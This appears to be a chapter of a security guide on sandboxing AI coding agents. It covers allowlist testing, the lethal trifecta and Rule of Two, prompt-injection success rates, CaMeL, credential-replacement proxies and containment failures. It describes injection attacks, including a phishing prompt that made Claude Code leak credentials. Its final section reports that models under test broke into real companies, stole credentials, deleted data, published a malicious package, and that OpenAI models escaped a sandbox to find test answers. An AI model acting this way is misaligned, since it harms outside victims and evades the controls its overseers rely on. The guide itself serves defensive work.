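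A decrypting proxy would be more trouble than it is worth for Ana's repair, because she can fetch one package in advance and remove `github.com` from the list. A company whose agents publish code all day can't remove its code host. It would have good reason to keep the rest of the list short and to decrypt traffic to that host, because a hostname rule can't separate its own repositories from everyone else's.

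### Checking that a refusal works

A firewall that fails to block anything can look the same as one that works, because permitted tasks succeed with both. For InsiderLLM's guide, Mark Bartlett tried several ways to cut off an agent's network access on Linux and found two that failed without an error. In one, a system service meant to run the agent without a network let all its traffic through. In the other, a firewall rule meant only for the agent's user account also rejected the last packets of other users' connections.

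An administrator should therefore test the refusals as well as the permitted connections. With Ana's list and Claude Code in Manual mode, three harmless requests would cover the main parts of the design:

| Request from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from `pypi.org` | The page arrives | The proxy works and permits listed hosts |
| Fetch a page from `example.com` | A prompt, which Ana declines, or a 403 refusal from the proxy | The proxy enforces the list |
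| Fetch the same page with a tool set to ignore the proxy | An error such as "Network is unreachable" or a failed name lookup | The sandbox has no direct route |

The third request matters most because, if it succeeds, the allowlist limits only the programs that follow it. Ana should also fetch `example.com` from an ordinary terminal, where it should work, so that she doesn't mistake a broken internet connection for a successful block.

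Ana has to have the agent make the requests, because commands she types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed request outside the sandbox, she should decline. For Codex, she can make the requests through the `codex sandbox` command, which on a Mac has an option to list what the sandbox blocked.

Logs help confirm which layer refused a request. Codex can export a record of each connection its proxy allowed or denied, and OpenAI's security team uses these records to investigate alerts and find rules that block too much. Copilot's firewall reports a refusal in the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A developer can then see whether the agent was trying to download a missing package or access something the task didn't require.

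If a proxy has rules about content, the administrator has to test those separately. Cowork's original proxy would have passed all three of Ana's tests, since it blocked hosts that weren't on its list. A test for the Files API problem would have sent a dummy file to a permitted host using a second test account's credential, and checked that the proxy blocked it. Administrators should repeat such tests after an update or a change to the list, because either can alter what the proxy lets through.

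## The argument that an agent with internet access must not hold sensitive data

Even a carefully tested allowlist can leave the agent some way to send data out. Ana could instead keep sensitive data away from any agent with internet access. Her SSH keys, her cloud credentials and the other client's code would have to stay out of the sandbox. The unpublished code in `shop` is sensitive too, but the agent can't repair the test without it.

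### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A language model can follow instructions that it finds in the content it reads, whoever wrote them.
2. The training and filters meant to detect such instructions sometimes fail.
3. One outward channel is enough to leak data.
4. Nobody can undo a leak.

If all four are true, an agent that can reach the internet should not hold data that its user can't afford to have stolen.

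Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. Some vendors say their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. Almost any tool can also send data out, for example by making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

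The fourth premise holds best for code and customer records, which their owner can't take back. Ana can cancel and replace a stolen key, but only once she knows about the theft, and the thief may have used the key by then. She may never find out. Anthropic points out that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised request that worked.

These premises show that a leak can happen. Whether Ana should withhold the data also depends on how likely a leak is, how much it would harm her and how valuable the agent's work is.

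### From the confinement problem to the Rule of Two

The argument is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. File permissions can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program might still send the data it processes to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

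Lampson listed six kinds of leak. In the simplest, the program wrote data to a file that its owner could collect later. The program could also encode information in the amount it billed for its services. The hardest leaks to block were covert channels, which were not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak something. He proposed more workable rules. Under the first, transitivity, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex apply this to the processes that a command starts. Under the second, masking, the customer determines everything that the program puts into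 the remaining channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list.

Anthropic's chat product uses something close to masking. Its web tool was designed to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the model couldn't leak private data by writing it into an address. In July 2026, Willison reported in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that a researcher had found a gap in this rule and that Anthropic had then closed it.

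Lampson's customer distrusted the program's owner. Ana may well trust the company that makes her agent, but a stranger whose text reaches the model can briefly take control of it. Willison described this newer situation in June 2025 as the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He wrote that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines all three. He had collected dozens of examples from commercial products. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources.

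Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the trifecta into a design rule four months later. Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

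| | Lampson's confinement | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user distrusts | The program | Text that reaches the model | Text that reaches the model |
| What the rule forbids | Any leak to someone other than the caller | Private data, untrusted content and external communication together | All three properties in one unsupervised session |
| Does it cover damage as well as leaks? | No | No | Yes, through "change state" |
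| Exception | The customer may accept a small leak through covert channels | None | Supervision |

If Ana installs the packages first and then turns the network off, the agent can no longer communicate with a stranger, so it doesn't have the full trifecta. But it still reads strangers' packages, holds the client's code and edits files. Read literally, the Rule of Two still requires supervision, because editing files counts as a way to "change state". Ana could provide that supervision by reviewing the edits before she runs the code outside the sandbox.

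Meta's rule is also too loose in one respect, because it allows an agent without private data to both read untrusted text and change things. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this combination can still do harm and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. For instance, such an agent could delete a public project that contains no secrets. Meta does say that its rule supplements least privilege rather than replaces it.

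### The strict rule and the weaker rule

People who cite this argument may mean either of two rules. The strict rule bars an agent with any internet access from holding sensitive data. The weaker rule, Willison's trifecta, forbids only the combination of all three of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Meta's version is looser still because it allows the combination under supervision.

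The two rules differ only for an agent that has private data and internet access but reads nothing untrusted. Almost no agent with open internet access fits that description. When Ana's agent looks up an error message, it reads whatever strangers have written about that error. Open access therefore both exposes the agent to untrusted content and gives it a way to send data out, so the weaker rule gives the same result as the strict one.

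An allowlist can separate them again, depending on what is on the list:

| Network access during the repair | Strangers' text from the network | Way to send data to a stranger | Strict rule on private data | Weaker rule on private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole internet | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The two PyPI hosts | Yes, in package code and descriptions | Narrow, but hard to rule out | Forbids it | Forbids it, unless Ana counts the narrow channel as closed |
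| A company's own server, with packages its staff have reviewed | Very little | Only if that server passes data on | Forbids it if the agent reaches the server over the internet | Permits it |
| None | None | None | Permits it | Permits it |

The third row resembles one of Meta's hypothetical examples, a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and can reach some production systems and change them without constant approval. To satisfy the Rule of Two, its developers filter everything that enters the model's context by author, and people review material that the filter has wrongly rejected. A large company can do this because it knows who wrote its code, but strangers wrote most of the packages in `shop`, so Ana can't, and their text is on her disk even when the network is off.

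The weaker rule describes the danger more accurately, because data doesn't leak just by being near a network connection. But the strict rule is much easier to check. Ana can confirm that a key isn't in the sandbox by looking for it. She could confirm that no untrusted text has reached the model only if she knew the origin of every file, error message and web page the agent has read. She may as well follow the strict rule for data the task doesn't need, since leaving it out is very little trouble.

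### What the phishing exercise adds

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The hostile prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague's request, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. An employee who had checked for the trifecta beforehand would have found private data and a network connection, but might not have recognized the pasted prompt as untrusted content. The weaker rule therefore covers this case only if users treat text they paste as untrusted, whereas the strict rule would have kept the credentials away from the agent in the first place.

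The model's own defences offered little protection because the harmful step was part of the user's request. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages and files does not address harmful instructions that come from the user.

The 25 runs all repeated one prompt. If the runs were independent, the result is consistent with a success rate of about 80% to nearly 100% for that prompt. The exercise phished only one employee, so it doesn't show how many would fall for such an email, and it gives little evidence of how other wordings or later models would do. Anthropic also tested its own product and has published only a short account. Still, an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the exercise is enough to refute the claim that a model will reliably refuse to send out credentials.

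After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Previously a person had to paste the prompt, but now agents could come across it without anyone doing so. The team added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Whether models now resist injection

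The second premise is weaker than it was in 2025, because models have become much harder to manipulate. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker had 100 attempts and could learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5 to 6%.

An attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time still matters if the attacker can try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 attempts at 0.1%, that is about 63%.

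Some newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 replaces the earlier benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top of it for several releases. The new one uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Other companies' models did worse. The best, Muse Spark, reached 16.5%, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. Anyone who relies on a model's resistance would therefore need to recheck it before switching to another model. Anthropic has since released more models, including Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

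The published figures also show that real attempts are not independent. The table compares the measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The row for Opus 4.5 uses older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
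| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 100 | About 10% | 5 to 6% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks with an added filter | 0.18% | 200 per scenario | 12 of 40 scenarios | 4 of 40 scenarios |

In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, though the gap for Opus 4.7 could be due to rounding. This is probably because successes cluster. The coding test had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts in each, and about 14 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in four scenarios. An attack that fails once against a task will often fail again for the same reason, and attacks on a vulnerable task may succeed repeatedly.

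The clustering of successful attacks in a few set-ups helps a defender less when the attacker has many targets. Suppose an attack works one time in ten on 1% of developers' set-ups and never on the rest, for an average success rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 times against one randomly chosen developer has about a 1% chance of success, because the other 99% of developers are immune. If the attacker instead puts hostile text in a popular package and 1,000 developers' agents each read it once, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim.

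Real attackers can also learn from failures and reuse a text that works, which raises their odds. But Anthropic points out that they usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 63% figure is therefore better read as a warning about small percentages than as a forecast.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the 1,130 attacks are such a collection. The coding test used an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, so an attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better.

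Additional safeguards reduce the rates further. The filter in the table's last row checks the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. It lowered the number of vulnerable scenarios for Opus 5 with extended thinking from 13 to 4. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. This is strong evidence of improvement, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the result is still consistent with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

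In August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation. His main doubt was about malicious packages. If a project's normal instructions tell the agent to run a package that steals data, the command may look routine to the reviewing model. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

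The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, fits that view. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, rather than trying to keep hostile instructions away from the model. OpenAI's security chief said it was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful.

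The improvement changes what Ana can reasonably risk. If a leak would set her back a few hours, a small chance of one may be acceptable. But the improvement is a poor reason to leave her cloud credentials in the sandbox, because the repair doesn't use them and she gains nothing by leaving them there.

### Source code and other data the task needs

A developer might object that source code is itself sensitive, so under the strict rule a coding agent with any internet access could work only on code its owner would be willing to publish. Attackers do want code, and Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration against Google's Antigravity editor in which hostile instructions were used to request pieces of the user's code as well as credentials.

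This objection shows that the strict rule is expensive for some data, but it doesn't make the data any safer. Ana can deal with each kind of data separately:

| Data | Does the repair need it? | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys and cloud credentials | No | Keep them out of the sandbox in every session |
| The other client's code | No | Keep it out of the sandbox in every session |
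| The code in `shop` | Yes | Install the packages first, then work without a network |
| Real customer records | Only if the failure depends on them | Use invented records |

For the third row, she would also have to turn off the harness's own web tools, because the network limits on commands don't cover them. The code would still go to the company that runs the model. This isn't exfiltration, since she chose to send it there, but her agreement with the client has to allow it. If the project were open source, she could leave the network on at little risk, as long as the folder contained no passwords.

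Some useful work requires both private data and an internet connection. An agent investigating a fault in a live service may need the service's logs, its database and access to the cloud provider. Anthropic has accepted the risk of this combination in its own systems, on the grounds that it would give up more and more by not using capable agents.

Limited access can make such work safer. Willison recommends that any credentials an agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. A proxy can also supply a credential without showing it to the agent. An agent with read-only access to a database can't damage the records, and Anthropic says it can deploy such an agent far more broadly than one that can write. However, the agent can still leak any record it can read.

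### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is invented data with the same form as real data. If the shop's test fails on an order with a missing postcode, Ana can create a fictional order without one. The agent can then use the internet freely, and a leak would reveal nothing about any customer. Anthropic similarly advises trying remote tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. The owners of these tools can change them after the user has approved them.

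Inventing records works less well when nobody knows what causes the fault. If the fault depends on an unusual character in one real customer's name, an invented order won't reproduce it unless Ana knows to include that character. Copying real records and changing the names is riskier than inventing them, because the remaining details may still identify people. It can help to have the agent examine the real records in a session without network access. Ana then writes a fictional example of the fault it finds, for later use.

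### Splitting the work between agents

A developer can also divide a task so that no single agent has the full trifecta. Suppose Ana suspects that a newer version of a package would fix her test. One agent could search the web and return a package name and version number. It would have no access to `shop`, so it would have no code to leak. Ana would download that version, and a second agent, which had no network and never read the web pages, would try it in `shop`.

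Anthropic recommends that an agent exposed to untrusted content return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that a system may then trust those facts too much because they came from one of its own agents. In Ana's case, a hostile page could make the first agent recommend a malicious package. The short format keeps the page's instructions away from the second agent, but Ana still wouldn't know whether the package is safe. If she tried it, the package could damage `shop`, but without network access it couldn't send the code out.

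Meta describes a similar division within a single session. An agent can start with internet access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch must be one-way because the agent may have read hostile instructions in the first stage, and these could still influence it if somebody restored the connection.

Files that persist between sessions can undo these divisions. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, because a program that keeps data from one call can release it in another. Coding agents usually do keep data, in notes files, saved settings and the workspace itself. If an offline session writes a customer's details to a log in `shop`, a later online session can read the log and leak them. Hostile instructions can persist in the same way. Anthropic warns that any that reach a memory file will load again each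 time the agent starts. Ana should therefore check what one session leaves behind before she gives the next one a network connection.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper, introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds the separation into the agent itself. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that determines which tools to call. Another model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values for the program to use. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse to send a private value to a recipient that the rules don't permit.

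If Ana asked such a system to email a client the date of the next meeting, a hostile sentence in her calendar might change the date in the email. It couldn't add a step that sent her other files to a stranger, because the program was written before any model read the calendar. CapScope, described earlier, applies the same principle by fixing an agent's permissions before the agent reads the project.

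Willison welcomed CaMeL as a break from more than two years of "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection. Two months later, though, he noted that such designs are for application developers and don't help users who combine tools themselves.

CaMeL's fixed plan is also difficult to use for programming, because an agent repairing a test chooses its next step from the last error message, which a package's author may have written. The agent can't do much debugging unless the plan can change in response to untrusted text, and allowing that gives up some of the protection. The fixed plan wouldn't have helped in the phishing exercise either, because the hostile text was the user's request. Only the rules about where private values may go could have stopped that leak.

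### Official guidance on data access

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It also advises using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance is not legally binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

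These two recommendations differ from both rules above. The ban on broad access would still allow an agent with an internet connection narrow access to sensitive data. The limit to non-sensitive tasks would keep such data from all agents, including those with no connection. A software company that applied this limit literally would presumably have to keep coding agents away from its private repositories.

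The detailed recommendations are more gradual. Organisations should start with limited access and expand it in phases as they learn how the agent behaves. They should restrict each permission to the exact resources, operations and time the task needs, and replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends. They should also use separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. Much of this advice would have little purpose if agents never handled sensitive data.

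The agencies also want a person to approve actions for which a mistake would do serious harm, such as network egress. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. If Ana left the network on while the agent worked on her client's code, Claude Code's Manual mode would come close to following this advice, but auto mode would leave the decision to another model.

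## Keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox

Ana's repair needs none of her credentials, so she can leave them all out of the sandbox. Some jobs do need a credential. Suppose her client reported the fault as an issue in a private code repository on GitHub, and Ana wants the agent to read the issue before it starts. GitHub shows the issue only to accounts with access, so the agent's request has to include a token, a string that a program sends in place of a password.

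If Ana put the GitHub token in an environment variable, any command in the sandbox could read it. Credential replacement avoids this by giving the sandbox a meaningless placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to GitHub.

### One request to GitHub

The agent's request for the issue involves five steps:

1. **Storage.** Before the session, Ana saves the token outside the sandbox and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it.
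2. **Placeholder.** The sandbox starts with a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which contains a random string.
3. **Request.** The agent runs a command that asks GitHub for the issue. The command copies the random string into the authorization header, the line of the request where GitHub expects a token.
4. **Replacement.** The proxy checks the host, finds the placeholder and puts the real token in its place. Encryption normally hides the header, so this has to be a decrypting proxy.
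5. **Reply.** GitHub accepts the token and returns the issue, which the proxy passes back to the command.

The command runs just as it would with a real token, so Ana can keep using her normal tools. If a malicious package copies the placeholder and sends it somewhere, the result depends on the destination:

| Destination | What arrives there |
|---|---|
| `api.github.com` | A request with Ana's real token |
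| Another host on the allowlist | The placeholder, which no service accepts |
| Any other host | Nothing, because the proxy refuses the connection |

The proxy should insert the token only in the header. If it also replaced placeholders in the text of a comment, it could publish the token on GitHub. The proxy described in E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* adds secrets only to encrypted requests. Anyone along the route could read a key in an unencrypted one.

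### Deno Sandbox, Docker Sandboxes and external sandboxes

Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, uses placeholders in this way. Willison (2026), in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, called this his favourite feature of the product and noted that the hosting company Fly had a project that did the same. Nine months later, his own external sandboxes included a version. Docker's version differs slightly:

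| | Deno Sandbox | Docker Sandboxes | External sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sandbox runs | Deno's servers | The user's computer or Docker's servers | The user's computer |
| Where the real key is | With Deno's hosting service | On the user's computer, or with Docker's cloud service | On the user's computer |
| What the proxy does | Substitutes the key in requests to approved hosts | Overwrites the authorization header in matching requests | Adds the key to requests to chosen hosts |

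Overwriting the header could also protect against theft like that in the Files API case, where Claude Cowork sent a user's files to a permitted host with the attacker's credential. A proxy that only looks for placeholders would pass such a request unchanged, but Docker's would presumably replace the attacker's credential with the user's, so the files would end up in the user's own account. Ana shouldn't count on this, though, because some programs' traffic goes through a second, transparent proxy, which Docker says doesn't insert credentials for AI services.

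According to Docker's *Credentials*, the proxy needs three settings: which requests to match, which header to write and what value to put there. The user supplies the value. The other two come from Docker's built-in definition of the agent or from a kit, a bundle of settings that somebody else may have written. A dishonest kit author could name their own server as the destination for Ana's token. Docker's *Manage credentials* requires users of newer third-party kits to approve the domains for each service, probably to prevent this.

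Ana should also check which sandboxes can use the token. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* explains that secrets for services such as GitHub are available to all future sandboxes by default, so a sandbox she creates later for an unrelated experiment could make requests as her. She can limit the token to one sandbox instead. If she replaces the token, existing sandboxes don't receive the new value until she updates them.

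SSH keys need a different method because SSH connections have no web header for a proxy to rewrite. Developers often load these keys into an SSH agent, a program (unrelated to AI) that holds the private key and uses it to sign login requests. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards requests from the sandbox to the SSH agent on the user's computer. Processes in the sandbox can't copy the key, but any of them can request a signature. Ana's keys give access to servers as well as repositories, so she should turn forwarding off unless the task needs it.

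Anyone considering Deno Sandbox should first check how long the service will continue. Cloudflare announced in October 2026 that it was buying Deno, and it plans to support Deno's best-known product, a separate program for running JavaScript, for only one more year.

### Keychains and session tokens

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords and tokens. Its virtual machine receives a different token for each session, with fewer rights than the user's own login. If a user noticed Cowork doing something odd with their invoices, that session's token could be revoked without the user having to sign in again elsewhere.

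Unlike credential replacement, this approach puts a real credential, the session token, inside the virtual machine. An attacker who copied it might be able to use it elsewhere until it expired or somebody revoked it. The protection comes from the token's limited permissions and short lifetime.

OpenAI has its engineers store their Codex login and the credentials for Codex's tool servers in the operating system's keychain. This keeps them out of ordinary files. Commands in Codex's sandbox can read most such files. OpenAI also restricts the login to its company workspace, so the company's logs record what Codex does.

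When the agent runs on somebody else's server, the operator has to keep the credentials separate. Anthropic designed Claude Code on the web so that git credentials and signing keys, which prove who made a commit, stay outside the sandbox.

Moving a whole harness into a virtual machine doesn't separate the credentials from the shell. According to OpenClaw, an open-source project for running agents that work for long periods, one process holds the agent loop, the credentials and the shell in most harnesses, so all three stay within the same boundary inside the virtual machine. OpenClaw instead puts credentials in a trusted gateway and runs commands elsewhere. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, adopted the same separation in 2026, according to the project. Docker runs the whole harness in its microVM but gets a similar result by leaving the keys with the proxy on the host.

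### Misuse of a key the agent can't see

Credential replacement prevents a thief from copying Ana's GitHub token and using it later from another computer. It would also have stopped Anthropic's phishing exercise from succeeding, because the file that Claude Code read and sent would have contained no working cloud credentials.

Ana's account can still be misused during the session. Like the harness, the proxy is a confused deputy, because it adds the token to every matching request, whether or not Ana wanted the request. If text in a package's documentation leads the agent to try to close every open issue in the client's repository, GitHub receives a valid token and closes them.

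Replacement also doesn't protect data that is already in the sandbox, such as the code in `shop`, the text of the issue or passwords in the project's own files.

| What could go wrong | Does replacement prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the copied token next month | Yes | |
| The agent closes the client's issues | No | A token that can only read |
| The agent opens another client's repository | No | A token for one repository |
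| The code in `shop` leaks | No | A short allowlist, or no network |
| A password in `shop/.env` leaks | No | Moving the file out of the workspace |

### Narrow rights and short lifetimes

For the issue, Ana should create a token that can only read issues in one repository and that expires the same evening. GitHub would then reject any attempt by the agent to close an issue. The token should not be able to create other tokens or keys, because a service would return those to the sandbox, where the agent could read them, and hiding the original would have achieved little.

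OAuth is a widely used system for delegated access. According to Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, the user signs in once and the other program receives a token with a defined scope and lifetime instead of the user's password. Auth0 criticised OpenClaw's skills, which are add-ons for its agents, for having no such tokens and no way to declare the permissions they need. Auth0 benefits commercially from this argument, but a token does have limits that a password lacks.

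A short lifetime mostly limits what a thief can do with a copied token. It helps less against an agent that misbehaves during the session, since closing a few dozen issues takes seconds. Read-only rights protect better against such changes, but not against leaks. Ending the session also helps when the key is outside the sandbox. Willison reported in February 2026 that Deno's sandboxes ran for at most 30 minutes. After that, code in the sandbox can make no more requests with the user's key, even if the key is valid for another year.

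Some tasks need broader rights. An agent that publishes its own repair needs a token that can write to the repository. Ana could limit the token's write access to `shop`, make it expire soon, and merge the change herself.

### Separate accounts for agents

Ana can also give the agent its own accounts. 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved the agent to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. 1Password calls this "directionally correct", though it sells password managers and so has an interest in agents having accounts.

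With a separate GitHub account, the agent starts with no access, and the client can invite it to one repository. GitHub then records the agent's actions separately from Ana's. If something goes wrong, the client can remove the agent's account while Ana keeps working. The disadvantage is another account to maintain. If Ana keeps adding permissions without removing any, the agent's account may end up with as much access as her own.

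Separate accounts matter more for persistent agents, which may work for weeks and take requests from a whole team. According to *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), OpenAI already runs several persistent OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. One of them, Androidclaw, has access to git, GitHub and logs, and an OpenAI engineer says it can trace a fault, find a fix, publish it and merge it. An agent with those rights could merge a harmful change without seeing a token.

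OpenAI says it runs such agents by combining agent identity, trusted control-plane services (the programs that manage the agents), Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, and observability (keeping enough records to follow what the agents do). Giving an agent its own identity lets a company's other systems recognise its requests and apply separate rules to them. Codex on an engineer's laptop uses the engineer's ChatGPT login instead, so OpenAI apparently uses both approaches.

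OpenClaw Enterprise, a platform for managing persistent agents, began at OpenAI and now belongs to the independent OpenClaw Foundation. It is meant to provide detailed permissions and firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. In September 2026, Lin considered it ready for internal pilots, though version 1.0 had not yet been released.

### Whose permissions an agent should have

Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and suspects the answer may be a blend of the two. Inherited permissions are simple, and they stop the agent from doing anything its user couldn't do. But they usually include far more than the task needs. For example, if Ana has access to twelve repositories, an agent that acts as Ana has access to all twelve, even if its task needs only one.

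An agent with its own identity can be given access to just one repository. But on a team, its permissions may exceed those of the person instructing it. Suppose the agent is allowed to merge changes and a trainee isn't. The trainee could get around this restriction by asking the agent to merge a change, because the repository would check the agent's permissions instead of the trainee's.

A system could avoid both problems by allowing an action only if the agent and the person asking for it both have permission. The trainee's request would then fail, and Ana's agent would still be limited to one repository. This requires the system to identify the person behind each request, which is difficult when an agent acts on an automatic alert or on instructions from another agent.

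Lens, a tool for managing Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers), combines the user's and agent's identities differently. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a proxy that can connect to a cluster with the user's certificate but sends each request under the agent's name and team. The cluster's administrator can therefore give the agent fewer rights than the user. For Amazon's cloud, Lens uses temporary credentials labelled with the agent, its organisation and its project.

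Ana works alone, so a limited token from her own account is enough while she watches the session. A separate account is worth setting up once the agent works unattended or takes instructions from other people.

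## What recorded containment failures show

Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers have published accounts of network limits, sandboxes and permission checks that failed. The most serious cases of 2026 happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing how well their models could break into computers. Ana's repair is much less risky, but the layers that protect her laptop can fail in some of the same ways.

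### Network access left open by mistake

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic searched for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Its blog post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations in six of those runs, which made up three incidents.

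Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

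| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth when Anthropic disclosed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records at one company | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
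| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The malicious package was on PyPI, the index that Ana's project uses, for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it.

Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. Ana's request that deliberately ignores the proxy is a small version of that check.

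Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had written that the real systems were part of the exercise. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing.

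Telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet connection therefore gave no protection, and it may have done harm, since the models could use it as a reason to treat real companies as imaginary. Anthropic suggests that the prompts should have specified which systems were in scope. That would have helped, but blocking internet access would have worked whatever the models concluded.

### A test sandbox that did not hold

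In July 2026, OpenAI models under test exploited previously unknown flaws in a package service that their sandboxes could reach, and gained internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

Unlike Anthropic's incidents, this one involved a working barrier. According to OpenAI, its outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, which had its own connection for downloading packages, so the firewall could contain the agent only if that service was also secure.

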